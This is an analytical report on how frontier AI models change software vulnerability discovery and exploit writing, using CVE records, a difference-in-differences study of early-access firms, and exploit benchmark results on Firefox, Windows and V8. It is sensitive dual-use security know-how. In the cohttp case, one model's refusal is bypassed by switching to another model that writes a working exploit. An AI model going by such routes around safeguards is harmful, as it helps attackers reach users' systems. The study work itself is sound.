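CVE records also lag behind discovery. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports of AI-found flaws directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws. Even a fixed flaw may not have a CVE identifier yet. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who used to receive an identifier from GitHub within two or three days and now waits three to four weeks.

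### Old flaws and new finders

Finding a flaw that has survived for many years in well-tested software is better evidence of improved search than finding one in recently written code. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions two such flaws that Mythos Preview found, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video-processing software FFmpeg.

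Anthropic chose those examples for its announcement, but Lbath and colleagues found the same tendency in the records. Between July and October 2026, monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as numerous as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the growth in all records, and the share of old flaws rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2–3% of records. The data therefore show that searchers are finding flaws in old code, but not that most of the flaws they find are ones earlier methods missed.

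The number of people credited with a flaw rose from 3,987 to 10,326. First-time finders' share of the credits had fallen every year since 2022, reaching 51% in 2025, but rose to 70% in 2026. The number of records that name a finder grew 2.1-fold while the number of finders grew 2.6-fold, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer records. If AI had mainly helped established experts work faster, that average should have risen. The figures fit better with AI letting newcomers do work that used to require an expert, though some newcomers may be experienced people using a new name.

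Maintainers' accounts support this. The rclone project received about 20 security reports on GitHub in its first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. The maintainer estimates that about 75% of them contained something that needed attention.

### Firms with early access to Mythos Preview

These totals can't separate the effect of one model from other events in 2026. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, allows a closer comparison. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. Mosk compared these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models.

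Mosk used the difference-in-differences method on monthly disclosures from October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

*N* is the number of flaws that a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect controls for permanent differences between firms, such as Microsoft having more code than a router maker, and the month effect controls for changes common to all firms. *Access* is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The estimated β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they would have if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm per month, on top of an earlier average of 29.

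Mosk tested whether the two groups were already diverging by rerunning the analysis as if access had begun a year earlier, and found no effect. Allowing the Glasswing firms their own long-term trend lowered β only to 0.687. The rise began in March 2026, when partners were already using the model privately.

When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the estimated increase was only about 40% and much less certain. That comparison had to stop in May because some of those 26 firms may have gained access in June. The effect relative to Chinese firms was small in the first two months and grew later, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. Some of the difference may also arise because the 26 firms could use better public AI models than the Chinese firms.

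The additional disclosures are unlikely to have come from a large backlog of old reports the firms had held back. If they had, many of the flaws should have waited a long time between the reservation of the CVE identifier and publication. But the median wait fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of disclosures that had waited more than three months didn't change relative to the Chinese firms. A vendor may reserve the identifier only once a fix is ready, so this wait doesn't measure the time from discovery to disclosure.

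The credits in the advisories are the most direct evidence that the firms themselves found more flaws. The average Glasswing firm published about four internally found flaws a month before access and 32 afterwards. This increase accounts for only about a third of the rise in disclosures, or two fifths if we include flaws whose advisories credit nobody. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, reported about three times as many flaws in these firms' products as before, and most of that increase came from people who had no credits in 2024. The 120% figure therefore probably includes flaws found by newcomers who used public AI tools and preferred to search well-known US products.

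### Ability and spending

The Glasswing firms received a better model and a reason to search harder at the same time. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more severe flaws than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. It later counted about 1,550 severe flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

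Disclosures at 262% above baseline are 3.6 times the baseline, which could mean that each dollar of searching finds 3.6 times as many flaws or that organisations spend at least 3.6 times as much on searching. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Epoch AI therefore called the practical advance in discovery uncertain, although it thinks Mythos Preview may be about as good at finding flaws as an elite security researcher.

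Earlier models had already found many flaws. According to Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 112 issues in the Firefox browser during two weeks of work with Mozilla in February 2026, and 22 of them received CVE identifiers. The security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all 12 previously unknown flaws in the January 2026 patch for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw somebody has already found is easier than finding it in a large program.

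The closest thing to a test on equal terms comes from curl, a data-transfer library that many programs include. People had already audited it heavily, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

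This result limits how many flaws earlier tools can have missed in curl, at least among those Mythos Preview can find. But it doesn't measure the difference between the models very well, because even a much better model would find little if few flaws remain. A fair comparison would run the old and new models on the same unsearched programs with the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one finds.

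The cost per confirmed finding would combine ability and spending in one figure:

cost per confirmed finding = (search cost per report + review cost per report) / share of reports that are correct

Lbath and colleagues put the share of correct reports at about 5% for those curl received in 2025 and 97% for AI-found reports at wolfSSL, which makes encryption software. If a maintainer needs half a day to review a report, each real flaw takes ten days of review at the first rate and about half a day at the second. For Mythos Preview, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Epoch AI thinks this accuracy, along with better judgement of severity, may be the model's main practical advantage in discovery.

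The Glasswing totals are too crude to show what it costs to find a vulnerability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, of which VulnCheck could link only 126 to published CVE records. If the firms had spent the full $100 million, the cost would have been about $4,300 per finding or $790,000 per published flaw. But the $4,300 figure counts unconfirmed findings, and the $790,000 figure leaves out flaws that are still waiting for a fix or were never credited to the programme.

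### Sparse and dense search

How much defenders gain depends on how much of the code each side searches. When search is sparse because it takes scarce human labour, defenders and attackers each examine a small part of the code and seldom find the same flaw, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. If AI makes defenders' search dense, covering almost all the code, they find most of the flaws that attackers would have found, and the attackers' stock of secret flaws should eventually run out.

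Fuzzing, an earlier form of automation, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. It takes work to set up for each program, and much important code has never been fuzzed. An AI model can start reading almost any code right away.

The argument can be written as a formula. Suppose there are *N* flaws, defenders find a share *d*, vendors fix a share *f* of those, and attackers find a share *a*. If the two sides search independently, attackers can use

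*N* × *a* × (1 − *d* × *f*)

With 1,000 flaws, some invented values give:

| Defenders find | Share of those fixed | Attackers find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 1% | About 10 |
| 75% | All | 1% | 2 or 3 |
| 75% | All | 75% | About 188 |
| 95% | All | 75% | About 38 |
| 75% | A quarter | 75% | About 609 |

If only defenders have better search, the number of flaws attackers can use falls from 10, the figure before anyone had AI, to 2 or 3. But if attackers have it too, the number rises to 188. When both sides have it, better search helps defenders only if they find nearly every flaw or if both sides tend to find the same ones. If attackers using the same model find exactly the flaws that defenders have found and fixed, the attackers have none left to use.

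It is therefore useful to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. If defenders find 300 flaws, attackers independently find 200, and 60 are the same, then defenders have found 30% of what attackers found. This suggests that the defenders' 300 flaws are about 30% of all the flaws, so the total is about 1,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If some flaws are easier for everyone to find, the overlap is larger and the estimated total is too low.

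Before AI, different people rarely found the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate from the research organisation RAND that others rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which fits sparse search. Comparable figures for AI-assisted search don't exist yet, but there are individual cases. In 2026, for example, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites, within six weeks. According to a timeline that Willison quotes, the security company Wiz had found it on 19 August with the help of AI models.

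One case can't show that collisions have become more common. At RAND's rate, the chance that two other parties independently rediscover a given flaw within six weeks is about 1 in 44,000, so we would expect about two such cases among 90,000 flaws. Outside researchers' reports to the Glasswing firms are better evidence. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and more in other companies' products. Others may have been finding the same flaws first, although the researchers' reports had already begun to decline in 2025.

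The assumption that defenders can find nearly every flaw is also unproven. The curl result is consistent with it, because repeated searches had left little for Mythos Preview to find. But CVE records were still rising in October 2026, and Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of old flaws running out. An earlier study found that flaws in OpenBSD became rarer after years of audits, yet Mythos Preview still found the 27-year-old bug there. Newer models may keep finding flaws that today's models miss, and programmers will keep adding new ones.

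The argument is weakest on fixing flaws. Mosk found no slowdown in how quickly Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws, but outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in only about a quarter of the 1,871 Anthropic reports that a security firm had reviewed first. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed, and a published fix protects only those who install it. The move to dense search could therefore help attackers for some time before it helps defenders.

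### Whether attackers gain as much

Attackers can stop searching once they find one suitable flaw, and they don't have to fix anything, whereas defenders have to find every flaw. But vendors have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the finished program. The Glasswing firms also had a better model than attackers could obtain, though that advantage was temporary. By October 2026, a published tool running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had searched a company's production code, and 94.5% of its reports were correct.

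VulnCheck measured how often attackers exploit flaws found with AI. By the end of June 2026, it had evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 linked to Glasswing. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the count, concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

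The count doesn't support the second half of that conclusion, because it includes only flaws whose finders disclosed them and mentioned AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI does neither, and if anyone later discloses it, the record will probably credit the investigator who noticed the attack. The 1.3% therefore measures how attackers respond to what defenders publish and leaves out the flaws attackers find themselves.

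The count is also imprecise. With 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, and with one case in 126 it runs from about 0.1% to 4.4%. Many of the flaws had been public for only a few months, so some slower attacks are still missing. The list of Glasswing flaws is probably far from complete, since Mosk's estimate implies hundreds more disclosures a month. Still, the count suggests that AI-found flaws have not been unusually attractive to attackers so far.

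Mosk's data are more relevant to the question because they include zero-day attacks on the same firms' products, regardless of who found the flaws. If defenders find the flaws first, there should be fewer of these attacks, but Mosk found no significant change in their number or in the number of flaws exploited soon after disclosure.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, as it does whenever disclosures grow and the number of exploited flaws stays the same. About 6.5 exploited flaws a month is 1.9% of the roughly 340 that the Glasswing firms disclosed monthly before April 2026. If disclosures rose by two thirds, the same 6.5 would be 1.1%.

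The unchanged number doesn't rule out a gain for either side. The data exclude a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, and before the launch attackers had probably already prepared many of the zero-days they used between April and September. Of the Glasswing flaws from the months after the launch, attackers first exploited only five between disclosure and day 90, far too few to tell whether the delay had changed.

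### A flaw found from a rumour

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a flaw was neither fully secret nor public. Somebody had used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to find a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, and had reported it privately. Before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the library, asked an AI agent to look for that general kind of problem in the affected code.

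Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related issues. The agent then produced a working exploit for a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy concluded that anyone with a rough idea of the flaw could have exploited it well before the public patch.

Madhavapeddy later opened the fix for public review, and about ten minutes later requests that matched the flaw began to reach the maintainer's own website. This is less surprising, because anyone who saw the fix could work back from it to the flaw, which is ordinary n-day weaponization. The connection is also less certain, because automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, and Madhavapeddy doesn't report how many similar requests the site had received before.

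The agent's search is harder to classify. The report had pointed to the code and the type of flaw, so the search wasn't strictly discovery, but there was no public patch or CVE record to work from. The 2024 GPT-4 experiment had already shown how much a description of the flaw can help.

Cheaper search makes a vague hint more useful. Suppose a program has 200 components, each of which could contain 25 types of flaw. An attacker who hears only the type of flaw has to make 200 checks instead of 5,000. Those 200 checks cost $20,000 if an expert does them at $100 each, but $200 if an AI agent does them at $1 each. With the AI agent, an attacker with $1,000 can search knowing only the type of flaw, without also knowing the component.

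This weakens the embargo, the period when people who know about a flaw keep the details secret until a fix is ready. Linux maintainers already ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as public, since others can probably find it too.

When it is easier to find a flaw from a hint, zero-day counts also become harder to interpret, because more attacks may begin with a hint, as the SharePoint attacks of 2025 did. The PHP flaw shows how hard it is to tell such attacks from real discovery. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended, but three parties knew about the flaw by then, and news of it leaked shortly before the patch. The date of an attempt isn't enough to tell whether the attacker found the flaw alone or heard where to look.

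## Measuring how much AI speeds up weaponization

Weaponization is easier to test directly than discovery. An experimenter can give a model an already patched flaw, ask for an exploit and run it to see whether it works. To calculate a speed-up, we also need to know how long people took to do the same work, and those figures are much rougher than the ones for AI.

### How long people took

The best data on how long people take to write exploits come from a private group of exploit developers, which RAND used as a stand-in for a nation state's team. Ablon had dates for 159 of the group's exploits and counted the days from finding the flaw to having a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. About 31% of the exploits took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

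These are calendar days, not days of work. A developer who got stuck might put a flaw aside for months, until a customer asked for it or another obstacle disappeared. Some customers wanted an exploit that worked on several versions of a product, which takes longer than making it work once. But the developers were specialists who could reuse parts of earlier exploits, and the data include only the flaws they managed to exploit.

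The developers had also found nearly all the flaws themselves, so they didn't have to work back from a patch. People in the trade told Ablon that finding a flaw generally takes longer than building the exploit. If so, even building the exploit instantly would save less than half the total time for a secret flaw, but nearly all the technical work for an n-day.

Mandiant's data cover attacks rather than exploit development. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first exploited 25 of them (42%) after the patch. They exploited 12% of the flaws in the first week after the patch and another 15% within the first month. These percentages appear to refer to all 60 flaws, which would mean that attackers exploited about 16 of the 25 within a month and only about nine later. Xiao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that 16 of the 25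 took a month or more to exploit, so they seem to have reversed the result.

The correction also changes the trend. With the corrected figure, attackers exploited about 28% of the n-days from 2018–19 within a week and 64% within a month. For Mandiant's n-days from 2023, CPO Magazine reports 29% and 56%. The shares exploited within a week and within a month therefore changed little between the two studies, and attackers got faster only on flaws that would once have taken many months to exploit. With the reversed figure, the share exploited within a month would seem to have risen from 36% to 56%.

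A controlled comparison would have people and a model work on the same patches, with the same tools and the same test of success, and would record the hours both spent on failures as well as successes. RAND's and Mandiant's data don't allow that comparison. RAND's developers worked on older software and started from vulnerabilities they had discovered themselves. The delays Mandiant measured end with the first reported attack, so they cover more than exploit development.

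### The Firefox and Windows tests

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of how well models turn patches into exploits. For the first part, they chose 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages. Each model worked on an isolated computer without internet access. It received the code change, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the developers' test for the flaw, the advisory, and the original reporter's proof of concept.

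The models first had to produce a proof of concept. An automatic grader accepted it only if it crashed the old copy of the engine but not the patched one. Six models had three attempts at each flaw, with a limit of three million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

For the flaws that had a proof of concept, the models then had three attempts to turn it into a working exploit, with the same budget. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that programs in the engine should not be able to reach, and fail on the patched copy. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that the researchers tested without its safeguards, exploited two, and two older models exploited one each.

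The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft patched them in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Each flaw could let a user with limited rights take full control of the computer. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch: the compiled program before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of its code, a list of the changed functions and Microsoft's advisory. The models could test their exploits on a running copy of Windows.

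The grader rebuilt each submission, ran it from a limited account on a fresh machine, and checked whether the machine crashed or the account gained full control. A language model also looked for cheating. The models again had three attempts at each flaw.

| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | 11 (61%) | 14 (78%) |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Exploits per triggered Firefox flaw | 18% | 57% |
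| Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | 15 (71%) | 18 (86%) |
| Windows flaws exploited | 0 | 8 |
| Exploits per triggered Windows flaw | 0% | 44% |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox proof of concept in about 12 minutes, had 13 within 40 minutes, and finished the last after about three hours. These times assume that the attempts run in parallel, since 13 attempts of at least 12 minutes each wouldn't fit into 40 minutes in sequence. The first of its eight working exploits took just under an hour and the slowest about 12 hours. Mozilla typically publishes a fix in its source code 19 days before the release that contains it, so all eight exploits would have been ready long before most users could install the fix.

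On Windows, the first proof of concept took 31 minutes and all 18 were ready within six hours. These times leave out about two hours of preparation, in which software reconstructed and compared the code. The 18 proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in usage fees, or $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, but a crash doesn't prove the rating wrong. The model also gained full control through a flaw in the lowest category, "Exploitation Unlikely", which is better evidence that a rating was wrong.

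In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 21 Windows flaws, and those eight successes cost $15,700. Specialists built the test environment, and no novices took part. The researchers go beyond these results when they conclude that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars.

### Triggering a flaw and gaining control

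The test makes it possible to split weaponization into triggering a flaw and gaining control through it:

share exploited = share triggered × exploits per triggered flaw

On Firefox, Opus 4.8 triggered 61% of the flaws and gained control in 18% of those, so it exploited 11% overall. Mythos Preview triggered 78% and gained control in 57% of those, so it exploited 44%. Most of this fourfold improvement came from getting from a crash to control, where the success rate rose 3.1-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for triggering flaws. Mythos Preview would have produced two or three exploits if it had exploited its 14 triggered flaws at Opus 4.8's rate, and about six if it had triggered only 11 flaws but kept its own rate.

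This comparison is slightly biased against triggering, because a success rate of 61% can't rise by a factor of more than about 1.6. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. The odds of triggering a flaw improved by a factor of 2.2, and the odds of exploiting a triggered flaw by a factor of 6, so the conclusion stays the same.

Triggering had improved earlier. Opus 4.5 triggered two of the Firefox flaws and exploited none, while Opus 4.8 triggered eleven and exploited only two. An archive of public exploits that accepts proofs of concept could therefore fill up faster once attackers and researchers have models like Opus 4.8. The delay to a working exploit for this kind of flaw should change mainly once they have models like Mythos Preview.

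The Firefox samples are too small to establish the difference on their own. The 95% confidence intervals for exploits per triggered flaw overlap, at 5–48% for Opus 4.8 and 33–79% for Mythos Preview. On Windows, the intervals are 0–20% and 25–66% and don't overlap, so the improvement in gaining control is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement in triggering flaws could easily be due to chance, since it amounts to three more flaws in each set.

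### What the times leave out

Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 Firefox flaws, taking 12 hours for the slowest, and used up its budget or gave up on the other ten. Because it exploited fewer than half of the flaws, its median time for all 18 is unknown. RAND's figure of 22 days also leaves out failures, and we don't know what share of their flaws the human developers failed to exploit. Dividing 22 days by 12 hours therefore doesn't show that AI works at least 44 times faster.

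The published times are also the best of several attempts. For each exploit, Xiao and colleagues added the fastest of three proof-of-concept times to the fastest of three exploit times. An attacker can match that by running three copies of the model at once, but has to pay for all three. If a single attempt takes three hours on average and the times are exponentially distributed, the fastest of three takes one hour on average. Extra attempts also raise the success rate. For example, a model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three.

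To see how much luck was involved, the researchers repeated the triggering task 50 times for each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 triggered only one every time. An attacker using Mythos Preview on those seven flaws would rarely need more than one attempt. The researchers didn't repeat the exploit task in this way.

The Firefox exploits would not have been enough to take over a user's computer. The models attacked the JavaScript engine as a separate program, without the rest of the browser and its sandbox. The sandbox limits what a compromised web page can do, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get past it. The Windows test used a complete operating system, but those flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has an account on the computer or some other way in.

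Results can also depend heavily on a few easy flaws. *Section 3*, a transcription of the cybersecurity chapter of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes an earlier test on Firefox 147. The model gained full control in 72.4% of attempts, but almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the rate fell to 4.4%. This problem affects the June test less because it counts each flaw only once, but its 18 Firefox flaws all come from one component. The researchers also chose a type of Windows flaw that a program could grade automatically.

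Anthropic tested its own models and had a reason to present Mythos Preview as exceptional, since it had already restricted access to the model on those grounds. Automatic grading makes it hard to exaggerate a single success, but it doesn't prevent a developer from choosing favourable flaws or from giving the model a test environment designed around earlier Claude models. Tests designed by other groups are therefore a useful check.

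### Benchmarks from other groups

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on two new academic benchmarks. Anthropic ran its own models on both, but other researchers chose the flaws and set the rules.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google Chrome. It awards points for 16 abilities on the way from a crash to full control of the engine, including its internal sandbox. All the models in this comparison could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so with any of them under the same conditions. The benchmark's developers checked the records of Anthropic's runs. The only other model to succeed on their leaderboard exploited two flaws with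 the help of proprietary software.

In one case, the public exploits for a flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt at a target. Reliability was also one reason some of RAND's exploits took years.

ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. The models start with a proof of concept, so the benchmark measures only whether they can turn it into an exploit that gains control. With a two-hour limit and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws, compared with 15 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that about 60–70% of the 898 flaws allow an attacker to gain control, so Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of those.

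The model gained control in another 69 tasks by using a different flaw from the intended one. Cheng and colleagues sensibly report these separately, because they may involve some discovery. Counting them as successes would exaggerate the model's ability to weaponize a given flaw.

These benchmarks are consistent with the Firefox and Windows results. Earlier models could already trigger many known flaws, and Mythos Preview was much better at using them to gain control. But ExploitBench and Anthropic's Firefox tests both use JavaScript engines, so they don't show that the improvement is equally large for other software.

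Success rates and costs differ greatly between targets. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes an experiment in which systems including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which predates Mythos Preview, produced more than 40 working exploits. Most tasks took under an hour, and a standard attempt cost about $30. The hardest took just over three hours and cost about $50, far less than the $2,000 per exploit on Windows.

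Epoch AI combined the benchmarks it had gathered into one index and fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons found the two models about equal, but they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

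The seven-month lead measures how unusual Mythos Preview's scores were given the speed of earlier progress. It doesn't measure how much faster the model writes exploits or how much sooner attacks will come. The index also covers more than weaponization. It includes attacks on whole simulated networks, which require operations, and a benchmark for defenders. The index isn't independent of Anthropic's evidence either, because much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench, which is Anthropic's own benchmark on programs that manage cryptocurrency.

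Epoch AI left the June n-day results out of the index because they had come out only days earlier and nobody knew how many of the flaws could be exploited. That number is needed to set the index's maximum score. The two-step calculation is uncertain for the same reason. If only ten of the 14 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview triggered can give an attacker control, its eight exploits are 80% of what was possible instead of 57%, and later models have little room to improve.

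### Open models and later models

By August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai had a model with some of Mythos Preview's abilities, and it planned to let anyone download it. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), compares it with its predecessor GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (flaws triggered) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.1 times |
| ExploitGym, two hours (flaws exploited, of 869) | 29 | 105 | 3.6 times |
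| ExploitGym, six hours (flaws exploited, of 869) | 39 | 130 | 3.3 times |
| ExploitBench (average score out of 100) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 2.2 times |

In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, so the test measures the triggering part of weaponization as defined here, although Z.ai describes it as a test of discovery. GLM-5.3's results follow the same pattern as Anthropic's tests, with a small gain in triggering flaws and a much larger one in exploiting them. Part of the difference is again because triggering had less room to improve, since GLM-5.2 could already trigger more than three quarters of the flaws.

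The two models share the same base model, so the whole gain came from the later stages of training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments. A developer that already has a capable model may therefore be able to improve its exploit writing without the expense of training a new one from scratch. Axios also reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights, the files needed to run it, by two weeks to strengthen safeguards.

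GLM-5.3 exploited 12% of the ExploitGym flaws within two hours, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's runs. The comparison is approximate because Z.ai used a slightly smaller set of flaws and adjusted the time limit for how fast each model usually runs. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits at a rate close to Mythos Preview's on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws. ExploitBench gives points for partial progress and lets models combine results from three attempts, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 doesn't mean it exploited 54% of the flaws.

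The leading closed models were still well ahead of GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's table, Claude Fable 5 exploited 181 of the ExploitGym flaws within two hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 216. Both exploited more in two hours than GLM-5.3 did in six. Fable 5's score may understate what the underlying model can do, because its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, except Fable has strong safeguards against misuse.

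The results also depend on the time limit. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each exploited about 36% more flaws when given six hours instead of two. A two-hour result therefore measures both speed and ability, and can understate the share of flaws a model is able to exploit.

Anthropic's next models after Mythos Preview brought smaller improvements. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development, though far above Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is better at finding flaws, which is part of discovery rather than weaponization.

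OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can't measure further progress. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen information about the 41 flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, while writing much less text. The new test is closer to what an attacker faces just after a disclosure, when there may be no published exploit to learn from.

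During the new test, GPT-6 Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit. An attacker with such a model may not have to wait for others to disclose every flaw needed for a complete exploit. A test of weaponization can also measure discovery unless the graders check which flaws the model used.

GPT-6 Astra still failed on many harder targets. The security company Irregular tested it on real software and hardware without planted flaws, where a task could require finding a new flaw, exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration, or both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more successes than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra failed most of the medium and hard tasks, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Because the tasks mix discovery with weaponization, the overall scores don't show at which of these steps the model failed.

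## Explaining why attack records may not follow laboratory results

In tests, AI models build working exploits within hours. But attackers still exploit only about 200 flaws per half-year within a month of publication, and the median delay in CISA's catalogue hasn't fallen since 2022. Both results can be right because a laboratory test ends when the exploit works, while an attack enters the records only after someone has used an exploit on a target and someone else has noticed.

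### Six explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Attackers don't yet use capable models at scale | Delays shorten once such models are easy to get |
| Catalogues miss or misdate attacks | Stored traffic and investigations reveal attacks well before the catalogue dates |
| Delays were already near their floor | The fastest cases stay the same, while delays of several months shrink |
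| Operations now limit attackers | Exploits appear sooner but attacks don't, so the gap between them grows |
| AI adds capacity | More flaws come under attack, or more victims per flaw, with little change in the first attack date |
| Defenders absorb the change | Attempts increase but successful break-ins don't |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Slow adoption is worth taking seriously because the flat series end too early. VulnCheck's figures stop in June 2026. Lbath and colleagues required 104 days of follow-up, so the newest flaws in their attack series date from about July. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview since April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has some of the same abilities, didn't come out until August. For most of the period covered, attackers probably had no model that was good at turning crashes into control. The catalogues also don't record which tools attackers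 used, so they can't show adoption directly.

Defenders could offset the change by finding flaws first, which would reduce zero-days, or by patching sooner, which would reduce the number of victims. Neither would stop a decoy computer from recording the first attempt to exploit a public flaw, so better defence can't explain all the flat timing figures. Patching has also been slow in the past. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for software on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

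### How much a faster stage shortens the attack

Suppose a stage takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster. The other stages still take 1 − *f* of the old total, and the improved stage now takes *f*/*s*. The whole attack therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

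Take an invented attack that lasts 40 days, 22 of them for building the exploit. AI cuts those 22 days to half a day, so *f* is 0.55 and *s* is 44. The other 18 days don't change. The total falls to 18.5 days, and a 44-fold gain in exploit building becomes a 2.2-fold gain for the attack. The result depends mostly on how the 40 days were divided at the start:

| Exploit building before | Everything else | Total after a 44-fold gain in exploit building | Whole attack |
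|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 36 days | 36.1 days | 1.1 times faster |
| 22 days | 18 days | 18.5 days | 2.2 times faster |
| 36 days | 4 days | 4.8 days | 8.3 times faster |

In the 22-day case, work other than building the exploit now takes up 97% of the attack time. A model that built exploits instantly would save only another half a day, while halving the other work would cut the total to 9.5 days.

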